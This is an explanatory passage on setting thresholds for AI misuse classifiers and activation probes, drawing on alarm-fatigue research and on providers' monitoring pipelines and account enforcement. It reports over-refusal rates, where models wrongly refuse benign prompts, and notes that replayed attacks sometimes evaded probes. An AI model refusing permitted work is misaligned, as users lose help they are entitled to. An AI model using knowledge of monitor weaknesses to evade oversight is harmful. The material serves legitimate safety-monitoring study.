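A provider's knowledge of a user can also change the likelihood ratio, because the same score may be ordinary for one user and unusual for another. For example, a penetration tester's harmless sessions might average 1.5 on the scale where other people's average 0, while harmful sessions still average 3. At the common criterion of 2.27, the classifier flags 22% of the tester's harmless sessions. If misuse is as rare for this user as for anyone else, the best criterion is about 3.8, which cuts the false-alarm rate from 22% to 1.1% but also cuts the hit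 rate from 77% to 22%. The new threshold is better under the stated weighting of misses and false alarms, but if someone did misuse the tester's account, the classifier would probably miss it. The score separates the tester's harmless and harmful sessions poorly, and moving the threshold doesn't change that.

A long record of flags does not by itself justify a higher threshold. The user's legitimate work may score high, which would favor raising the threshold, or the user may be more likely than others to be seeking prohibited help, which would favor lowering it. A verified contract with a security firm is better evidence for raising it, because it makes a bad purpose less likely.

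### Moving along the curve and raising it

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) reports measurements that show both what a threshold can do and what it can't. The researchers work at Reflection AI and built a probe for the company's model, Beam. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text), so it takes far less compute to run than a second language model that reads the whole conversation.

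The researchers trained the probe on 52,387 conversations and tested it on another 6,282, of which 2,828 contained something harmful. About half of the test conversations came from deployment, and the rest came from outside vendors and an automated attacker that tried to get harmful help from AI agents. A language model divided each conversation, or trace, into chunks (single requests, actions or explanations) and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless by answering a series of policy questions. It left a chunk unlabelled if its answers gave no clear verdict, and the researchers excluded those chunks from the scoring. This probably makes the results look better than they should, since a classifier is most likely to get unclear cases wrong.

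To calibrate the probe, Alfano and colleagues used a separate validation set and chose thresholds that flagged at most 1% or at most 5% of its benign traces. One chunk above the threshold was enough to flag a whole trace. They calibrated on traces because a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise benign session. They then kept the thresholds fixed for all the tests:

| | 1% setting | 5% setting |
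|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmful traces flagged | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Benign test traces flagged | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Benign security requests flagged | 2.00% | 5.73% |

The classifier flags 5.44% of benign traces, and the matching hit rate is the 94.1% for whole traces, not the headline 93.1% for harmful chunks. These two rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2. The 1% setting also gives about 3.2, so the two settings are points on the same ROC curve. The 1% setting avoids most of the false flags but misses more than three times as many harmful traces.

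Which setting is better depends on the base rate. If the hit rates for test traces and the false-alarm rates for ordinary coding held in a population of 10 million sessions with 1,000 cases of misuse, the 5% setting would produce 941 true flags and about 56,000 false ones. The 1% setting would produce 802 true flags and about 9,000 false ones, so about 8% of its flags would be true. The looser setting would therefore add about 340 false flags for each additional case it caught, and a provider should choose it only if it thinks a miss is more than about 340 times as bad as a false flag.

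Raising the ROC curve took more training data and a different probe design. The probe kept improving as the researchers added examples, with no clear plateau up to about a million labelled chunks. It also did better than a simpler probe that had no memory of earlier text, mainly on chunks. On a measure of the ROC curve at false-alarm rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.884 against 0.835 for chunks and 0.950 against 0.939 for whole traces. Its advantage over Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that the researchers used to read and score the text, was also larger for chunks. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3 detected 72.7% of harmful chunks, far fewer than the probe, and 92.6% of harmful traces, nearly as many. The new design is much better at finding where in a session the harm occurs, which matters for interrupting an answer, but only slightly better at identifying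 which sessions a provider should examine.

The last two rows of the table matter most for personal thresholds. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of 750 benign security requests, a tenfold difference at the same threshold. The real gap may be wider, because the first figure is for whole sessions and the second is for single requests, and one session may include several requests.

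Sensitivity was also lower on the security requests. In the same test, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests at the 5% setting, which gives a d′ of about 2.4. Raising the threshold for security workers would therefore miss more harmful requests for each false flag avoided than the results for whole traces suggest.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) choose a threshold for flagging attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false flags. This is the optimal rule in another form, with the weights standing in for the base rate and the harm from each kind of error. They give the most weight to false flags on benign traffic unrelated to security, which makes sense for a product with many ordinary users. But the validation data they used to set the threshold contained no "hard negatives",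 the benign prompts that are most difficult to tell from attacks, which appeared only in the training and test data. This method can produce a threshold that suits the average user very well but takes little account of penetration testers.

Comparing two classifiers at the same flag rate shows most clearly whether the curve has risen. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Anthropic with classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set an older and a newer system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and asked people to try to break both. The older system checked requests and replies separately, while the newer one checked each reply together with its request. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2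 in 226,000 on the newer one, less than half the rate. The counts are small and the two systems protected different models, but a change of threshold can't explain the improvement.

After further changes, Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original version, and resisted attacks better than any other system the researchers tested. If weapons misuse is as rare as one would hope, nearly all of those flags are still false alarms. The improvement may be harder to repeat in cybersecurity, because Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful prompts there closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones.

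### How false flags accumulate

A rate that looks negligible for one session can become a near certainty for a regular user. If each harmless session has a probability F of a false flag, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in n sessions is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a user has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 sessions. An engineer who starts four sessions every working day reaches 1,000 in about a year. The risk rises much faster in security work. At the rates Alfano and colleagues measured for benign security requests, the chance of at least one false flag passes 50% after 12 requests at the 5% setting and after 35 at the 1% setting.

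A provider might want no more than 5% of regular users to receive a false flag in 1,000 sessions. That would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per session. With a sensitivity of 3.2, the hit rate at that threshold would be about 24%, if the scores still follow bell curves that far into the tails.

In practice, a user's flags are not independent, because people tend to repeat the same kind of work. An average false-flag rate of 0.1% per session could arise because 1% of users trip the classifier in a tenth of their sessions and everyone else never does. After 1,000 sessions each, those 1% would have about 100 false flags each and the other 99% would have none. A personal threshold can help most when false flags are concentrated like this, but the average rate does not show whether they are.

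False flags also accumulate in ways that affect decisions about whole accounts. If one flag were enough for a suspension, the 0.1% classifier would eventually suspend most of its regular users. Requiring three flags in 1,000 sessions would reduce a harmless user's chance of suspension from 63% to 8%, again assuming that flags are independent, but it would miss anyone who misused the model only once or twice.

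Repetition also helps attackers. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe flagged most of them at the 5% setting, but it missed at least one successful attempt for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attacks sought. The attacks were not adapted to the probe, and an attacker who could see which attempts it caught would probably do better.

### When someone else makes the final decision

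The optimal rule above assumes that the classifier acts alone. Many alarms instead advise a person who has other information and makes the decision. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled automated monitors in factories, cockpits and power plants as one detector and the human operator as another. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the monitor the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. In the model, this threshold was not the best for the monitor and operator together, and designers could achieve large gains by accounting for the operator's workload.

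The device's threshold and the operator's affect each other because an alarm is stronger evidence of danger when the device sounds it less readily. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 2, an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 22 (50% divided by 2.3%) if the device's threshold is set at 2, but by only 5.3 if it is set at 1. The operator should respond much more readily to the first alarm. Meyer and Kuchar explain that a designer therefore has to work out the best thresholds for the person and the device together.

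*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) tested the idea in a driving simulator. Drivers earned money for making safe decisions about when to overtake, and a device warned them when the probability that the gap was too small exceeded a threshold. The threshold that was best for a device acting alone produced no misses but frequent false alarms, while the threshold that was best for the driver and device as a team missed some dangerous gaps but gave no false alarms. Drivers performed best with the team threshold, but they still did better with the other threshold than in a control setting where the device never sounded.

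The team threshold works for overtaking because drivers watch the road even when the device gives no warning, so they can catch some of the hazards it misses. A reviewer at an AI provider usually sees only the sessions that the classifier flags. The reviewer can correct a false flag but not a miss, because nobody checks the unflagged sessions. This suggests setting the threshold lower than if the classifier acted alone, which is the opposite of the adjustment for overtaking.

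For example, suppose a reviewer upholds 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones, and examining a flag is a twentieth as bad as wrongly acting on it. Suppose also that the classifier has a sensitivity of 3, that 1 in 10,000 sessions is harmful, and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly acting on a flag. Adding the reviewer lowers the classifier's best criterion from 2.27 to about 1.54, so it flags 93% of harmful sessions and 6.2% of harmless ones. After review, the provider acts on 84% of the harmful sessions and 0.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 77% and 1.2% without review at the 2.27 criterion.

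This is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's score. In practice both read the same text, and a student's question about an exploit can mislead them both. Meyer and Kuchar warn that the benefit of combining two detectors is often small, and that shared information reduces it further. Even with independent information, a person with a sensitivity of 1 and a device with a sensitivity of 2 can reach at most 2.06 together. Two detectors each with a sensitivity of 1 can reach 1.3, so a second opinion helps most when it is about as good as the first.

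At the lower threshold, reviewers would also have to read more than 600,000 cases, 6.2% of 10 million sessions. Providers can avoid this by having a second classifier review the flagged sessions instead. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a classifier that uses little compute passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. The first stage can produce many false positives because a flag there leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. Kramár and colleagues let their probe decide the cases with very high or very low scores and send the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

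When the second decision-maker is a person, the calculation depends on them judging the thousandth flag as carefully as the first. In the experiment by Lehto and colleagues, when the warning's threshold produced frequent false alarms, four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored the warning and overtook when it was risky.

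## How people respond when alarms are often false

The four drivers who ignored a warning in the overtaking experiment may have stopped noticing it, or they may have noticed it and decided it was probably wrong. Both would look the same to an observer, and most studies of alarm fatigue do not distinguish between the two.

Habituation and learned distrust differ in what reverses them. A new sound or a long enough break usually restores a response that habituation has weakened. Someone who closes the same browser security warning every morning without reading it may notice it again if its design changes. A person who distrusts a device will probably still doubt it if the manufacturer changes the sound, but should respond more readily after its alarms have been right a few times.

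An experimenter could separate the effect of getting used to alarms from the effect of distrusting them by keeping the number of alarms constant and changing only how many are true. Many experiments instead add false alarms to the true ones, which gives people both more alarms to get used to and more reason to distrust them.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm loses influence when people stop acting when it sounds (a loss of compliance) or stop assuming that all is well when it is silent (a loss of reliance). In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms reduce compliance, because they make the alarm less believable when it sounds, and that misses reduce reliance, because they make its silence less believable.

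This response is also rational. In the earlier example of a misuse classifier with a 90% hit rate, only about 8% of flags were correct, but only about one in 100,000 unflagged sessions was misuse. Someone using that classifier has good reason to doubt a flag and to be almost certain that an unflagged session is not misuse.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measure both quantities as shifts in the person's own criterion:

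compliance = criterion without the device − criterion when it sounds

reliance = criterion when it is silent − criterion without the device

In the earlier example from Meyer and Kuchar, the best criterion was −0.69 without the device, −1.32 when the device sounded and 0.31 when it was silent. An ideal user would therefore have a compliance of 0.63 and a reliance of 1.00.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, a failure the students had to report. One group worked alone, and another had a perfect aid that gave a spoken alert when the gauge failed. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but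 raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two imperfect aids were each right in 60% of trials and had the same sensitivity, so they differed only in their threshold for raising an alarm. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Response time when the aid caught a failure | Student's final sensitivity (d′) |
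|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as students with the miss-prone aid acted on its rare alarms as fast as students with the perfect one. Students whose aid gave false alarms responded about four times slower, probably because they checked the gauge each time. They still wrongly reported a failure after about a third of the false alarms, and they detected failures significantly less well than students who had no aid.

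Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage reliance too. While the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, its users tracked the target worse than users of the perfect aid, as if they kept checking the gauge, even though their aid never missed a failure. The evidence is mixed, though, because false alarms barely changed how often students agreed with an aid that was correctly silent. They agreed 93% of the time if the aid was perfect, 92% if it was prone to false alarms and 82% if it was prone to misses.

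The false-alarm-prone aid also gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, so students who expected to have to check its alerts might reasonably have looked at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that such preparation should have made the students' decisions faster, and they were slower. They also suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to regard the whole device as unreliable.

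Other experiments disagree about whether frequent false alarms also harm people's other work. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes in simulated drone flights (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*) and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention to the gauges and away from their other work, although the experiment had little statistical power. But when Wickens and Colcombe (2007) made a cockpit traffic alert more prone to false alarms (*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*), pilots complied less and did better at their other task, apparently because they had stopped letting the alert interrupt them. Some researchers have also found that misses reduce compliance slightly. Meyer's prediction that false alarms lower compliance has therefore held up better than the idea that each kind of error has only one effect.

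### Answering only some of the alarms

The standard reference on the cry-wolf effect is Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Later work by James Bliss and others examined how closely the rate at which people respond to an alarm follows the rate at which it is true. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this type, in which people did a demanding manual task while an alarm of varying reliability sounded. Most participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true.

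Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are true, is usually a poor strategy. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and nothing indicates which ones. A person who answers a random quarter of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, while a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If missing a true alarm is more than three times as bad as answering a false one, the best policy is to answer every alarm. Matching makes sense only for someone who can tell which alarms are more likely to be true. In related research, about 10% of participants answered either every alarm or none, and they may have understood the problem better than the majority. They explained that this left them the most attention for their main task.

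A recent experiment found that drivers did not match their responses to the reliability of the warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed 48 licensed drivers short dashcam videos, half of which contained a hazard, and played beeps during half of the videos. For one group 80% of the beeps coincided with a hazard, and for the other group 50% did. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. The statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect too small to detect.

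The group whose beeps were 50% reliable was right to ignore them, because they had no relation to the hazards. At 80%, a beep multiplied the odds of a hazard by four, so ignoring it meant losing useful information. The loss may have been small, because participants located about 93% of hazards correctly anyway. Drivers who are tired or looking elsewhere might have made more use of the beeps.

In a companion experiment with 46 drivers, Song and Wolfe played beeps that never gave a false alarm but missed a fifth of the hazards in that part of the test. These beeps did help drivers locate hazards clearly faster than without beeps, whether the beep came as the hazard began or half a second earlier. Drivers located the hazard 289 milliseconds after it began in the first case and 77 milliseconds after in the second. This suggests that people tolerate misses better than false alarms. However, every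 video in that experiment contained a hazard, so the drivers only had to decide where it was.

Song and Wolfe also discuss simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally with collision warnings that had different false-alarm rates. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session, whatever the rate. Drivers in the simulator studies heard at most eight false alarms, while Song and Wolfe's own participants heard at least 20. In one of the simulator studies, distrust helped when the device missed a real hazard. Drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive device coped better than those whose device had been perfect until then.

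### False alarms that people can understand

Many false alarms in real cars have an apparent cause, such as a vehicle pulling into a parking space ahead. Drivers treat these quite differently from alarms with no apparent cause, such as a beep during an uneventful video.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared two kinds of inaccurate alarm in a driving simulator. Their 64 participants drove through a town for 27 minutes and met 17 traffic events, five of which required them to act. One group had no warning device, and another had an accurate device that warned of those five events. The other two groups each received 12 extra alarms, so only 29% of their alarms were accurate. One of these groups received what Lees and Lee call false alarms, which came at random moments. The other received what they call unnecessary alarms, which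 came when another vehicle did something that could have become dangerous but did not.

Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a car manoeuvring ahead is a reason to brake even without an alarm. How they responded to later, real hazards is better evidence. Drivers who had experienced unnecessary alarms braked more often than those with the accurate device, while those who had experienced false alarms slowed down less and swerved more. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 for the device with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate one and 2.5 for the one with false alarms. The two inaccurate devices sounded equally often and were equally accurate, so neither the number of alarms nor the share of true ones can explain the gap in trust between them.

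The damage was limited. Half of the drivers also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen, and these distracted drivers released the accelerator sooner with any device, even the one with random alarms, than with none. The type of device made no measurable difference to how drivers responded to the one hazard that appeared suddenly, and collisions were rare in every group.

By this classification, most of the false warnings that a personal threshold removes are unnecessary ones, which did not harm trust. However, Lees and Lee warn that drivers could find unnecessary alarms annoying after longer use, and half an hour in a simulator is too short to test this.

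Bauder, Paula and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, describe an earlier experiment with 80 drivers that had similar results. False warnings made the system less effective and less acceptable, but drivers minded them less when they could see a reason for them. Song and Wolfe add that a driver who can think of a plausible cause for a beep will consider it unnecessary rather than false. They think this could explain why simulator studies find more tolerance than their own experiment did, since a continuous drive offers many more possible causes than a video of a few seconds.

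### Alarms that people can check

The best-known evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where computers sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded.

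Five facilities are too few to detect small differences reliably, and they may have differed in other ways, such as traffic or staffing. Still, the early responses suggest a reason for the result. Controllers watch the same radar picture that the computer uses and often see a conflict developing. They can judge each alert by what they already know, so a history of false alarms matters less.

It is risky to count unanswered alerts as evidence of fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many alerts were very brief. A controller may have already dealt with the problem, or the aircraft may have been diverging. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used alert durations and controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of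 en-route conflict alerts in the United States were nuisance alerts. Their estimate depends on treating a lack of response as a sign that the alert was unnecessary, but a researcher looking for fatigue might interpret it as neglect.

Drivers can also reject a false alarm when they can see that it is wrong. Bauder and colleagues had 32 people follow a slower car in a simulator, then falsely warned them that it was braking hard. The participants reacted appropriately, and the researchers judged that such a warning was unlikely to cause an accident. Half of the participants had earlier received a correct warning about a broken-down car hidden behind a bend, and had reacted without losing time searching for the cause. They seem to have relied on what they could see, and on the warning when the hazard was hidden.

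Checking an alarm takes more time and effort when the evidence is hard to read. The gauge that Dixon and colleagues used required mental arithmetic, and their students lost more than a second on every true alarm. A driver can check a warning with much less effort by glancing at the car ahead. When checking is this easy, people can treat an unreliable alarm as a prompt to look, and it does little harm even if it is rarely right. The same alarm can leave people worse off than having none if checking is slow.

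### Workload and stakes in hospitals

A nurse who hears a monitor alarm from the corridor often has to walk to the room to check it, usually while other patients are waiting. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and called for treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

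The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. This table gives the times in minutes, according to how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The modelled times come from a regression that uses the whole spread of responses:

| Recent non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
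|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily, and the slowdown came from the slowest responses. A quarter of the alarms from the noisiest ward patients went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for the quietest patients.

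These figures fit alarm fatigue, but they also fit other explanations. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, and the noisiest group in intensive care contributed only 27 alarms. The count of past alarms also included those from the same patient whose next alarm the nurse answered slowly. A nurse who has already checked a restless child several times has good reason to think that the next alarm also comes from a loose sensor, so a slow response may reflect accurate knowledge of that patient rather than fatigue with alarms in general.

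*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only two hospital studies that had tested the link between alarm exposure and response time. One was the study by Bonafide and colleagues. In the other, on an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but response time was not associated with exposure to false alarms. If that is right, the slowdown came from the number of alarms, which suggests habituation or overwork more than distrust.

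*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a larger Swedish study, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. Response time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was high-severity, and for about every five when it was low-severity. The two busier hospitals averaged an alarm every 30 seconds. If the relationship is linear, doubling that rate would add about one second to the response time for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff apparently kept responding quickly to the most serious alarms by letting the others wait.

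In the experiment that Weibull and colleagues describe, participants responded less well to alarms when the main task became harder and when alarms came more often, which supports the role of workload. False alarms can also add to workload. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system and judged 313 of them false. Of 26 controllers, 73% reported that false alerts increased their workload, and 38% reported that they reduced their awareness of the traffic. These are the controllers' own impressions, so they do not show that anyone responded late to a true alert, but they suggest that an alarm can burden its users even if they continue to handle it correctly.

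Slow responses to hospital alarms have persisted. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a follow-up at a children's hospital, found that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable and that nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond.

### Whether trust recovers

The driving experiment by Weibull and colleagues offers some direct evidence on recovery. Eighty people drove on a simulated motorway and received three alerts, one of them false, that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. The false alert came first for half of the drivers and second for the others. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

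Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the next real ambulance or police car by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the final alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the delays were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. A single true alert therefore removed most of the harm from a false first alert. When the false alert came second, the average delay rose from about 1.6 to 3.6 seconds, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

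This recovery followed a single false alarm and happened within half an hour, so it is weak evidence about a nurse who has heard thousands of them. A person who has stopped responding may never find out that the device has improved. Bonafide and colleagues suspect that nurses respond faster to a patient's alarms after an earlier one has led to a rescue, but they recorded too few such events to test this.

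Telling people whether their decisions were correct may help them to accept a good alarm, but it may not teach them to disregard a bad one. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a simulated quality-control task with one of two aids, and told half of them after each decision whether they had been correct. The better aid was right in 90% of its alarms and could tell good products from faulty ones more reliably than the students could, but they trusted it only about as much as their own judgement and did not follow it enough. Feedback increased their trust in the aid, their use of it and their final accuracy. The poorer aid was right in 70% of its alarms and was worse than the students at telling the products apart. Students followed it more than they should have, and feedback did not correct this.

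Feedback of this kind requires someone to know soon after each alarm whether it was correct. A driver usually does, because they can see whether the ambulance arrives. The feedback would also address only distrust. If people have stopped noticing an alarm, showing them that it is usually right will not make it more noticeable. Changing the sound or reducing the number of alarms for a while is more likely to work.

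### Whether there is a reliability cut-off

The experiments do not support a fixed level of reliability that an alarm must reach before people will use it properly, although researchers sometimes quote 70% as the point below which an aid is worse than none. Dixon and colleagues tested two imperfect aids that were both 60% reliable, but only the one prone to false alarms left students significantly worse at detecting failures than no aid. Drivers trusted a collision warning that was right 29% of the time when they could see what had triggered it, while Song and Wolfe's participants ignored beeps that were right 80% of the time.

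A limit on the number of false alarms people will tolerate doesn't explain the findings any better. Song and Wolfe suggest that tolerance may end below 20 in a session, but a single false alarm slowed the drivers who received it first. Emergency staff who hear an alarm every 30 seconds still confirm the serious ones quickly. Weibull and colleagues think that false alarms start to matter when they outnumber true ones. That fits their own results, but it doesn't explain why drivers trusted a device whose alarms were mostly unnecessary.

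"Reliability" can mean different things. Dixon and colleagues count every trial, including those in which the aid was correctly silent, while the 29% for collision warnings is a share of alarms. The two measures differ greatly when the event is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a misuse classifier that never raised a flag would be right about 99.99% of the time. A rule that at least half of all flags must be true would be too strict, because it would reject every optimal threshold calculated for the classifier with a sensitivity of 3.

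## How AI providers flag accounts now

When a misuse classifier flags a request today, the flag usually goes to other software, and reviewers see only some of the accounts that are flagged repeatedly. OpenAI describes this process in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Suppose a penetration tester with an ordinary account asks Astra to write an exploit to prove that a client's server is vulnerable.

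### Checks on a single request

The first check is Astra itself, which OpenAI has trained to refuse prohibited requests. Most of the published error rates for this step are for biology. In OpenAI's own test, Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use biology prompts, up from 91.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly refused 2.2% of benign prompts, up from 1.1%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

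SecureBio's figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for Sol, so on that test the newer model caught more harmful requests because it refused more readily, and it was no better at telling them from benign ones. On OpenAI's test, sensitivity rose from about 3.6 to 3.9, if a safe response to a dual-use prompt counts as a hit. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the prompts differed and SecureBio also counted evasive answers as refusals.

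OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for Sol. These figures are only hit rates, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

If Astra starts to answer the tester, two layers of monitors examine the conversation. The first is a set of fast classifiers that detect only whether the subject is cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. Some take the model's activations as input. If any classifier raises a flag, the conversation goes to the second layer, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The tester's request is obviously about security, so the first layer will almost certainly flag it, whatever the tester's purpose.

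The safety reasoner assigns the response to one of OpenAI's threat categories, if any applies, and blocks high-risk responses. For users without special access, it also blocks some dual-use help, such as developing exploits that chain several flaws. The tester will probably get nothing useful. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra with standard safeguards completed only 2.4% of the tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit.

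In higher-risk uses, the system stops sending text to the user when another set of activation classifiers detects signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. A separate check then examines the content, and the system either blocks the answer or resumes it. If that check is correct, a false flag from these classifiers only delays the answer.

OpenAI tested the two layers of monitors on synthetic examples, borderline cases from real traffic, and conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't measure how often the monitors flag ordinary users, who produce few borderline cases.

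Anthropic has measured its classifiers on ordinary traffic. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month starting in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which flags don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. For every query the system would have refused, about 109 others triggered the probe but passed the second check.

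The fall from 0.38% for the original classifiers to 0.05% probably overstates the improvement for users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the earlier figure as the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations (about 19 of them), while the newer figure is a share of queries. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of a flag, a conversation of eight queries would have about a 0.4% chance of at least one. Cunningham and colleagues also report a refusal rate of 0.073% per query for their own version of the older design. On that comparison, the new system cut refusals by about a third.

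An intermediate version without the probe refused even fewer queries (0.036%). The researchers preferred the final system because it needs about an eighth of the computing power and seemed harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the intermediate version, but these counts are too small to show that either version is more robust.

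None of these rates apply to Anthropic's strongest models. The classifiers in the trial covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and protected a less capable model. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards also covered cybersecurity and most ordinary biology. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology queries at first so that it could release the model while it refined the classifier. In its system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. This fits the rule for the best threshold, because missed misuse does more harm when the model is more capable.

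Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a similar two-stage check for Gemini, in which a language model classifies the cases where the probe's result is uncertain.

### From a flagged request to a restricted account

In early 2026, OpenAI was already restricting some accounts' access to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. Users whose accounts lost access could regain it by joining a trusted-access programme, which required them to verify their identity. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone and said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

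By September it had only partly done so. The monitors on Astra check individual conversations, but OpenAI still assesses accounts. Its reason is that a user can combine individually permissible steps across several sessions, products or accounts into a harmful operation, which no check on a single request can detect.

An account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to the strongest capabilities, or suspend or ban it. It may also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, which shows that it expects some flagged users to be honest. OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

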